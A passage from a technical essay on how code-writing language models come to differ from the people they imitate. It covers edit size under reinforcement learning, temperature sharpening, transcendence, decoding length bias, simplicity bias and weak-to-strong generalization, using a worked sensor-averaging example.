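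Research on small edits supports this. *PreciseCoder* (2026) identifies rewards based only on tests as the root cause of unnecessary editing during reinforcement learning. When researchers reward small edits instead, models make smaller edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), this worked for Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which repaired at least as many programs as before. *CROCODIL* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model also made smaller edits after reinforcement learning, even on tasks it could already solve, whereas prompting did not consistently have that effect. *PreciseCoder* warns that rewards for edit size can somewhat reduce correctness.

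More training against tests could explain why newer models write longer patches. Nobody seems to have checked this, and companies change many other things between releases.

### Isolating the effect of imitation

A proper test would give people and models the same tasks, instructions and programming language. The tasks would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might remember a human solution. Researchers would then sample programs from the *base model*, which has had only pretraining, and from the same model after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. If the base model already wrote simpler programs than its demonstrators, later training could not be the cause.

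The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. The developers' patches in SWE-bench Verified are the versions that projects accepted, which may be tidier than most code in a pretraining dataset. A model could therefore write longer patches than those developers and still imitate programmers in general faithfully.

The programs would also have to do the same thing, but keeping only those that work favors short ones. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of 20-line and 60-line solutions, and each line has an independent 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake. About 82% of the short solutions and 55% of the long ones work, so 60% of the working solutions are short, even though the model had no preference for either length. A study that keeps only passing programs, as *ProgramBench* roughly does, would need to apply the same filter to people's first attempts.

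Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) made the nearest published comparison of training stages in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of coding models on the same tasks, and also fine-tuned a base model themselves, testing it at intermediate points. They report that the tuned models commonly added unnecessary surrounding code, and in one example extra branches made the program fail. They didn't compare the length of the code with human solutions. Instruction tuning also trains models to imitate answers, often ones that another model wrote, so the tuned models may have been copying a wordier demonstrator quite accurately.

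The deletion experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues changes only the examples, so it gives cleaner evidence that demonstrations affect how much code a model leaves behind, but it has no human baseline for length. No published study appears to compare programs with the same function written by people, by a base model, and by that model after each of the two later training stages.

### What to expect by task and stage

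The claim that trained models write simpler solutions than people is false in general. It is most useful for large programs written from scratch, where a much shorter result is normal and missing functionality is the first thing to suspect. In repairs to existing code, models more often differ from people by adding extra material, and a reviewer can infer little about models' general habits from an unusually short patch. For short exercises there is no safe default, so any claim has to specify the programming language and the measure used.

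There is less evidence about how each training stage affects code length. We don't yet know whether pretraining makes code shorter in practice. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's code shorter or longer, depending on the examples. Reinforcement learning can also do either, depending on how solutions are scored, and the experiments on edit size are fairly convincing evidence of this. So if a current model returns the one-line mean for the sensor readings, its training on human code is only one possible cause, and a less likely one than it first appears, because models have been found to add checks to other people's programs.

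## How copying many people removes their differences

A model trained on many people's answers can give the most common one every time, even if most of them wrote something else. This happens when something besides imitation favours the model's most probable outputs, such as a low sampling temperature, a search for the most likely text, or later training on people's ratings. Imitation alone wouldn't cause it, because a perfect imitator would give each answer as often as the people did.

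### Imitation keeps the variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tests whether imitation training itself makes outputs more alike. It measures variety by *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same task are identical. Whole programs almost never match exactly, so for code it uses the average structural similarity between two programs instead. The model's figure divided by the figure for people is 1 if both are equally varied, and more than 1 if the model's answers are less varied.

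Before fine-tuning, four small models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 on programming problems from CodeNet, a collection of human solutions. The two Gemma models' programs were more alike than people's, and the two Qwen models' programs were less alike. Fine-tuning on accepted human programs moved all four ratios closer to 1. The same researchers proved that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the crowd's. A model that imitates the crowd almost perfectly must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety, while a model trained on too little data can have too much or too little.

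An average similarity score could fail to show the loss of one protective step, especially since this score ignores the specific values in a program and so does not distinguish -999 from any other number. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute a narrow range of answers to imitation itself.

### The formula for temperature

Suppose a model gives choice $i$ a probability of $p_i$. At a temperature $T$ above zero, the program that samples from the model uses these probabilities instead:

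$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$, this squares each probability, so a choice that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely choice approaches 1. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, call this limit greedy decoding.

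### How a divided majority loses

In the original sensor example, 60 of the 100 programmers wrote the one-line mean, so a model at temperature zero was at least following the majority. Now suppose that only 40 write it. The other 60 guard against -999, but they do so in four different ways, with 15 programmers using each. These are the first lines of the five versions:

```python
return sum(readings) / len(readings)          # 40 programmers
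valid = [r for r in readings if r != -999]    # 15
total, count = 0, 0                           # 15, then a loop that skips -999
readings = list(filter(lambda r: r != -999, readings))   # 15
if -999 in readings:                          # 15, then raise an error
```

If we treat each version as a single choice, the model includes some kind of guard 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, just as the programmers did. At 0.5, the one-line mean has a weight of 0.40², or 0.16, and each guarded version has a weight of 0.15², or 0.0225. The four guarded versions add up to 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, so the model includes a guard only 36% of the time, and at a temperature of 0 it never includes one.

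| Temperature | One-line mean | Each guarded version | Any guard |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 9% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 2% | 7% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This is vote-splitting, as when a candidate wins an election with 40% because four similar rivals share the rest. As in the original example, the length of the code does not affect the outcome.

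The example also assumes that the five versions begin with five different tokens. Real systems apply the temperature to each token in turn, so the first token determines which version the model writes. If all 60 careful programmers instead began with `valid` and differed only later in the line, the first token would be `valid` with probability 0.6 and `return` with probability 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 would then raise the share of outputs with a guard to 69%, and at a temperature of zero the model would include a guard every time.

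Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is different from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In their toy case, one answer has a weight of 0.40, and two answers that share a first letter have 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole answers favours the single answer, by 0.16 to 0.125, but squaring the weights of the first letters favours the pair, by 0.25 to 0.16. Whether a guard survives can therefore depend on whether careful programmers tend to start with the same word.

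### Removing mistakes with the same arithmetic

The numbers in the table would be the same if the 40 programmers had written the correct function and the other 60 had made four different mistakes, 15 programmers each. In that case, the variety lost at lower temperatures would be error. The model would be right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 64% of the time at 0.5, and always at zero.

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Transcendence* showed that an ideal imitator reproduces the average of its demonstrators, were mainly interested in this benefit. They say that a model *transcends* its demonstrators when it has a higher expected reward than the best of them. If $R(f)$ is the average reward of $f$ over the test tasks, $\hat{f}$ is the model and $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the experts it learned from, the condition is

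$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The relabelled crowd doesn't quite meet this condition if the same 40 programmers are right every time, because the model can only tie with them. Suppose instead that on each of many tasks, every programmer has a 40% chance of being right and a 15% chance of making each of four mistakes. Every programmer then scores about 0.4. With enough programmers, the right answer will be the most common one on nearly every task, so the model will score close to 1 at temperature zero.

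At a temperature of 1 it would still score only 0.4. The same researchers prove that an ideal imitator can never beat the best expert at this temperature if every expert is equally likely to have answered each task, because its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards. Lowering the temperature far enough lets the imitator beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would.

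They tested this on chess by training separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, drawn from about a billion games on the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the text of the games, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish a rating, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

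At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They beat their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The gain came mostly from a few positions. In games played by the model trained on the weaker group, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

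The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. The researchers suggest that these players' moves were less varied, which leaves less error for a vote to cancel, and their measurements are consistent with this. However, they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, mainly openings and endgames. They also didn't change the variety of the games while holding skill constant, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

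### When the most common answer is right

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, identify three ways an imitator can beat its demonstrators. In the first, which they call *skill denoising*, the imitator removes the demonstrators' scattered mistakes by effectively taking a vote among them. To study this, they built a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew only some of them. When an expert didn't know a fact, it gave a random wrong answer, such as the wrong country, independently of the other experts.

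With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the trained model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the right answer usually has the most support. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

This works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If they share a misconception, it can become the most common answer, and a lower temperature then makes the model repeat it more often. In the sensor example, the 40 programmers who forgot about -999 all made the same mistake, probably for the same reason, while the correct solutions varied. The correct answers also have to coincide, as they did in the simulation, where each fact had one exact wording.

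*Skill selection* happens when experts write mostly about what they know, and it doesn't rely on voting. Suppose an instrument specialist gets 90% of sensor tasks right and 30% of web tasks, and a web developer has the opposite record. Each averages 60% over an equal mix of tasks. If each wrote 80% of the training examples in their own field and the other wrote the rest, a perfect imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, in both fields, even at a temperature of 1. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply because the experts are not equally likely to have answered each task.

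For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence of this kind requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on task $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the training example for that task. In words, the better expert on a task has to be the one who tends to write about it. In their simulations, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

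Skill selection could preserve the guard. People who work with instruments probably write most of the code that reads them, so guards should be more common in that code than in averaging code in general. The model can use this difference only if it can recognise the context from the task. A request to "average these readings from the cloud sensor" makes the context clearer than a request to average a list.

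The remaining mode, *skill generalisation*, covers questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital. A model with a billion parameters correctly answered 34% of such two-step questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The proposed explanation draws on how networks tend to learn simple internal rules, which is a separate mechanism from voting.

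### Noise and care expressed in many ways

A low temperature suppresses scattered mistakes, but it can also suppress a sensible idea that people write in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the second problem in multiple-choice questions. A model might divide its probability between "computer" and "PC", so that a worse answer with only one usual wording scores higher than either. In the sensor example, support for the guard is likewise divided among four pieces of code.

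Counting behaviours instead of texts can partly fix this. If an evaluator draws 100 functions at a temperature of 1 and runs them all on [10, -999, 14], about 45 will return 12, about 40 will return -325 and about 15 will raise an error. Skipping the -999 is now the most common result. Scattered mistakes wouldn't add up like this, because they usually produce different outputs. The method needs an input that contains -999, since all five versions return the same number on [10, 12, 14].

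How often sharpening helps seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved answers on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia. Those answers are usually short phrases from the passage, so there are few ways to write the right one. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested eight sampling and search methods on six benchmarks that included mathematics and code. Changing the method or its settings to get more probable outputs did not reliably give more correct ones. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its more probable answers were not consistently better either. They used fairly small open models, of up to about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but their results show that sharpening does not always help as it did in chess.

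### Why the likeliest text is often short

A different procedure searches for the most probable complete output instead of choosing one token at a time. This search can be strongly biased towards short outputs. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each further token can only lower it. For example, a good 20-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.6 has a probability of about 0.00004. If the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to stopping immediately, an empty translation is more probable than the good one.

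Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. When the researchers required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were just above that minimum, so the problem was not limited to empty outputs.

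Researchers had already seen translations get worse as the search for the most probable one became more thorough. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) named the general problem the "inadequacy of the mode", where the mode is the single most probable output. According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), some researchers blame small errors in a model's probabilities. When no single output has much probability, a tiny error can determine which one ranks first.

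Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model would have this problem. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some of the training examples have one of 10 bad outputs instead. A bad output becomes the most probable one only if more than a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, each with a tiny probability, so one bad example in a trillion is more than enough. Searching this perfect model for its most probable output would then always return a bad one, even though sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

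Their opposite case is a crowd of writers who have a 1 in 10 chance of misspelling each word in a 100-word story. A sampled story has 10 misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the most probable story has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled. Searching for the most probable text therefore removes varied errors and amplifies uniform ones, much as a low temperature does in the sensor example.

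The problem persisted in a larger language model, LLaMA-7B. Yoshida and colleagues found that, after pretraining alone, the model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions fine-tuned on examples with complete answers, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Empty responses were more common for open-ended requests than for questions with one clear answer, as expected from the argument about varied good answers.

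Length is only part of the cause, since a predictable token barely lowers a solution's total probability. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a total probability of 0.74, while sixteen tokens at 0.9 each have 0.19. A long block of standard code can therefore be more probable than a short, unusual expression. A protective step makes a solution less probable because it adds choices. Programmers can call the filtered list `valid`, `clean` or `good`, and each extra name splits the probability further.

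These findings don't apply directly to ordinary use at temperature zero. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token without checking which complete output is most probable. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, it missed the most probable output for 73.6% of sentences, which kept it from producing overly short translations. It never returned an empty translation, and its translations were slightly longer than the human ones, with a length ratio of 1.02. The bias towards short outputs matters more when a system generates several complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest total probability.

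### Raters who prefer typical text

Some services only allow a temperature of 1, but the model may have had its probabilities sharpened before anybody samples from it. One possible source is the people who rate answers for reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, which means that they give higher ratings to familiar-sounding text even when it is no more useful. For a given task, they model the reward for an answer $y$ as

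$$\text{reward}_y = u_y + \alpha \log p_y + \text{noise}$$

Here $u_y$ is the answer's real usefulness and $p_y$ is its probability under the model before this training. The number $\alpha$ measures the bias and is zero if raters don't care about typicality.

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical answers, but the preference may not be purely a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

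Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The best possible model under that objective gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$p_y^{\gamma} \, e^{u_y/\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ is $1 + \alpha/\beta$.

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their probabilities to the power $\gamma$. This is the temperature formula with $\gamma$ in place of $1/T$, except that it applies to whole answers. Talwar and colleagues derive the same sharpened distribution for a model whose only reward is the log-probability of its own answers.

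Suppose that $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so that $\gamma$ is 2, and that raters consider all five sensor functions equally useful. The guard's share then falls from 60% to 36%, the same share as at a temperature of 0.5, even though the user samples at 1. This sharpening acts on whole answers, so it doesn't matter whether the guarded versions start with the same token. Raters who value the guard can restore its share to 60% by scoring each guarded version about 0.98$\beta$ higher, but raters who see the function run only on [10, 12, 14] have no reason to do so.

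The measured 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula because it comes from per-token probabilities and one dataset's rating scale. The strength of the effect on code is also unknown, since HelpSteer consists of general responses to prompts.

Preference ratings can't be the only cause of narrowing after pretraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. On a scale where 100% is the most varied, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after training on preferences. The larger fall came before the preference training. One explanation that fits the findings of Skobelev and colleagues is that the fine-tuning examples were less varied, and the model imitated them well.

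Some of the lost variety can be recovered. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, after preference training, Tulu-3 retained about 67% of the base model's variety when asked for several poems with a probability for each, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. A programmer could similarly ask for five different ways to write the averaging function, though these experiments didn't test whether that brings back protective steps.

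Raising the temperature may do much less. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were asked to choose uniformly at random from a set of options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases the top option was more than 14 above the others on the logarithmic scale that temperature divides. A gap of 14 makes the top option about 1.2 million times as likely as another option at temperature 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2.

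## Simple rules inside a network and short outputs

Research on neural networks, including language models, often reports a *simplicity bias*, meaning that a trained network tends to fit its data with a simple function. This does not by itself explain why a model writes short programs, because the function is the whole rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a model that writes code, that rule covers every possible task, and it can be simple even if the programs are long.

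Suppose a model starts every program with the same 40-line licence notice. The notice makes every output 40 lines longer but adds little complexity to the model's rule. Another model might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions from a memorised list. Each output is one word, but if the answers follow no pattern, describing the rule takes about 1,000 bits, one for each question.

In the sensor example, "always filter out -999" and "never filter" are about equally simple rules. The careful programmer follows a more complex rule, filtering when readings come straight from the sensor but not when an earlier program has already cleaned them. A bias towards simple rules would push a model to treat all averaging tasks alike, but wouldn't by itself determine whether the model always filters or never does.

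### Evidence that networks favour simple rules

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked how often each function comes up when the parameters are random, before any training.

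Their small network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returned a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random settings would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the researchers estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had lists that compress well, as a list of 128 zeros does. This agrees with a general bound from information theory,

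$$P(f) \leq 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate description length of the list, and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on the function.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this bias matters after training. The researchers used networks whose bias they could weaken by spreading the starting parameters more widely. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. Networks with the stronger bias did much better on the unseen inputs than those with the weaker bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

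The function that a strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the less biased networks typically learned something more complex. The strongly biased network is a clear case of a student simpler than its teacher, but every output is still a single digit.

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a mild preference for simplicity wouldn't be enough to offset that growth. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancels it. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, the functions with a complexity of 100 would together be about 34 million times as likely as those with a complexity of 50.

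It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that no proof yet connects an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data.

### When the simple rule is wrong

A network could tell white swans from bears in most pictures by colour alone, but it would fail on polar bears. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce an experiment on artificial data. One input feature predicted the right class 95% of the time with a single straight boundary. Several others predicted it perfectly, but needed a boundary with six pieces.

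The trained networks reached about 95% accuracy without using the complex features, which were perfectly predictive. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. So the networks had enough capacity and data to learn the better rule, but the simple feature kept them from doing so. The researchers only conjecture that this happens widely outside their datasets.

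Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this on more than 20 existing datasets. They trace the bias largely to the ReLU, a standard function that each unit of a network applies to its input, and they replaced it with alternatives tuned to each dataset. This barely helped on image classification but clearly helped on tables of data and on predicting numerical values, where the improved networks had learned more complex functions. Their explanation for tables is that a small change in an input can require an abrupt change in the output. One example is a column that uses -999 to mark missing values, where the right treatment changes at exactly that number.

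With more data, a network can learn an exception that it had ignored in favor of a simpler rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes learning as a search for the shortest total message, made up of a rule and whatever information is needed to recover the data using that rule. The theory predicts that a network moves to a more complex rule only once that rule shortens the rest of the message by more than the extra length needed to describe it. Networks followed this pattern on a partly artificial benchmark.

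Suppose that 10% of averaging tasks involve raw sensor data, and that programmers add a filter in all of those tasks and no others. The simple rule "filter 10% of the time, whatever the task" leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per example about whether there is a filter, while the rule "filter if the data is raw" leaves none. If the second rule takes 200 more bits to describe, it makes the combined description of rule and data shorter only after about 430 examples. With fewer examples, a model that favors the shortest combined description would learn the simple rule, and at a sampling temperature of zero it would never filter.

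A large pretraining collection probably contains far more than 430 examples of any common exception, so the danger is greater for rare exceptions and small fine-tuning sets. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can also harm a group whose cases are more complex for the model, even when the groups are equal in size.

### Training a network on its own answers

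In *self-distillation*, developers train a network, then train a new one of the same design on the first network's predictions instead of the original labels. The new network receives no new information, but it often does better on unseen data. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) explained this in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, using a setting where they could write down the trained function exactly.

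There are $K$ training inputs $x_k$ with labels $y_k$, and training picks the function $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (f(x_k) - y_k)^2 + c\,R(f)$$

The penalty $R(f)$ might, for example, be larger for functions that bend sharply, and $c$ sets its strength. Any list of $K$ labels is a sum of $K$ fixed patterns, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. In the solution, the amount of pattern $j$ is its amount in the labels multiplied by

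$$\frac{d_j}{c + d_j}$$

where $d_j$ is a positive number, larger for patterns that the penalty affects less, such as smooth ones. Every factor is below 1, so training shrinks all the patterns, but it shrinks the rough ones most.

The next round starts from these shrunken labels and shrinks them again by factors of the same form. If $c$ stays at 1, each fit keeps 90% of a smooth pattern with $d_j = 9$ and 50% of a rough one with $d_j = 1$. After five fits, 59% of the smooth pattern remains but only 3% of the rough one. In the actual analysis, $c$ changes each round because every fit has to reach the same training error. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the ratio between smooth and rough patterns still grows at least exponentially over a guaranteed number of rounds. The function therefore depends on fewer and fewer patterns, which they call *basis functions*, and each student is simpler than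 its teacher.

Self-distillation can't be repeated indefinitely. Each fit allows an average squared error of up to $\epsilon$. Once the labels have shrunk until their average square is at most $\epsilon$, the function that always returns zero is within that limit, and the process collapses to it. With 11 noisy points from a sine wave, self-distillation at first improved the fit, then flattened the wave too much, and collapsed after the third round. Image-recognition networks also got better on test images at first and then worse with more rounds, while their accuracy on the original training labels fell.

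The simplification depends on the penalty. If the first network fits its labels exactly, its predictions are the labels, so every later round reproduces the same model. Copying alone therefore doesn't make the student simpler, just as training with cross-entropy alone doesn't make a model's programs shorter.

### Students that beat their teachers

A student can also differ from its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on answers from much smaller ones. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

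$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model reaches with correct labels. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 0. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

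The effect is now routine with small open models. In one test of social common sense in *Trust Functions* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 55.8% before fine-tuning. Its 0.6-billion-parameter teacher scored 43.6%, but fine-tuning on the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 72.2%. Correct labels would have raised it to 73.4%.

Much of this gain probably comes from pretraining and not from a preference for simple rules. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes it to features the student already had, which the teacher's labels draw out. Simplicity can also contribute. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of recognising a car's brand, where a teacher uses the car's complex shape and a student uses the logo. The teacher's mistakes about shapes are almost unrelated to logos, so for the student they are random noise that averages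 out over enough examples. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for a simple model that a student with a stronger penalty on complexity can correct a teacher whose penalty was too weak.

A student model is more likely to copy the mistakes in its labels when they are easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students did substantially better than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved when they could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly. When the errors fell on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, students picked them up much faster than a weak model's ordinary errors.

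A bias towards simple rules can therefore remove irregular mistakes. But the programmers who forgot about -999 all made the same mistake, and it is a simpler rule than the correct one, which treats -999 as an exception.

### Disagreement as a measure of gain

If a student differs from its teacher, it would be useful to know whether the difference is an improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions all of it is. Let $d(f, g)$ be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. For a student $s$, a teacher $w$ and the true function $f^*$,

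$$d(s, f^*) \leq d(w, f^*) - d(s, w)$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement, or *misfit*.

The theorem requires that:

- the student is as close to the teacher as any function available to it, in squared error over all inputs and not just a sample;
- the available functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available;
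- the true function is one of them.

The proof is geometric. Convexity means the student could move straight towards the truth without leaving the set. The student is already as close to the teacher as the set allows, so no such move can bring it closer. The angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

For example, suppose a student must predict a correction for each of two instruments but can only give both the same number. The teacher's values are 10 and 16, so the student's best fit is 13. If the true correction is 12 for both, the difference between the teacher's values is only noise, and the student removes it. The teacher's average squared error is 10, the student's is 1, and the misfit between them is 9.

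If the instruments do differ and the teacher's 10 and 16 are correct, the student still answers 13 and the misfit is still 9. The teacher's error is now 0 and the student's is 9, so the entire misfit is error the student added. The theorem doesn't apply because the truth is outside the student's set. The teacher and the student each give the same answers in both cases, so you can't tell a correction from a lost exception without knowing the true values.

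Charikar and colleagues saw both outcomes in experiments. When eight-layer networks learned from two-layer ones, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the roles, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same reversal happened without a swap when they reduced the pretraining data, because the smaller networks then learned better features than the larger ones. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to determine which model is better.

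Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity condition but requires the student to be close to an average of the teachers that could have trained it.

The amount of training also matters. Burns and colleagues found that students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the teachers' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that students with exactly the teacher's capacity gain most from an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. In pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that smaller teachers improved a student with 8 billion parameters on downstream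 tasks but made it worse at predicting text like its training data. So whether a departure from the teacher counts as a gain can depend on the test.

### Whether simple rules make answers shorter

None of the experiments on simple rules could have shown an effect on output length, because their outputs were single digits, class labels or numbers. In theory, losing an exception shortens a program only if the exception adds code. Suppose 90% of averaging tasks involve raw data and need the filter, while 10% involve clean data and don't. At a temperature of zero, a model that has learned only these proportions would always filter, so its programs for clean data would be too long.

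The nearest evidence on length comes from self-distillation in language models, where the teacher is often the same model with extra information. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that it can shorten a model's mathematical reasoning while reducing performance by up to 40%. They attribute the decline to the student expressing less uncertainty. A teacher with rich information expresses little uncertainty, and the student learns to do the same, although it needs to express uncertainty on unfamiliar problems. This resembles the loss of a protective step, but the student is copying a more confident teacher, so a bias towards simple rules isn't needed to explain the result.

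Self-distillation can also make answers longer, and the length seems to depend heavily on how the teacher writes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) compared six self-distilled versions of Qwen3-8B with the original on competition mathematics. At the 200 mark in training, all six wrote longer responses than the original, which averaged 3,719 tokens with its reasoning mode off. Versions whose teacher had reasoning on averaged more than 16,500 tokens, while those whose teacher had it off averaged between 4,621 and 7,138.

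A direct test would use two sets of demonstrations, one where a rare case needs an extra step and one where it needs one fewer. If models missed the rare case equally often in both, simplicity bias would explain the missed exceptions but not a general preference for short programs.

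## When a departure from the demonstrators is alignment and when it is drift

To classify the one-line mean as alignment or drift, an evaluator needs to know whether the sensor readings are clean, what the programmers who filtered out -999 were trying to achieve, and whether the model left the filter out because nobody needed it. The programs themselves are poor evidence of the programmers' goal and the model's reason.

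### Why a step is there

Suppose one of the careful programmers wrote this longer version:

```python
import math

def average(readings, missing=-999):
    # The logger writes -999 when a measurement fails.
    valid = [r for r in readings if r != missing]
    return float(sum(valid)) / len(valid)
```

The one-line mean lacks five things that this version contains, and the programmer had a different reason for each:

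- **Accident.** The programmer needed `import math` for an earlier attempt and forgot to delete it. Nothing uses it now.
- **Habit.** In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another dropped the remainder, so programmers learned to call `float` first. Python 3 keeps the remainder, and the call no longer does anything useful.
- **Explanation for readers.** The comment is for colleagues who don't know what -999 means.
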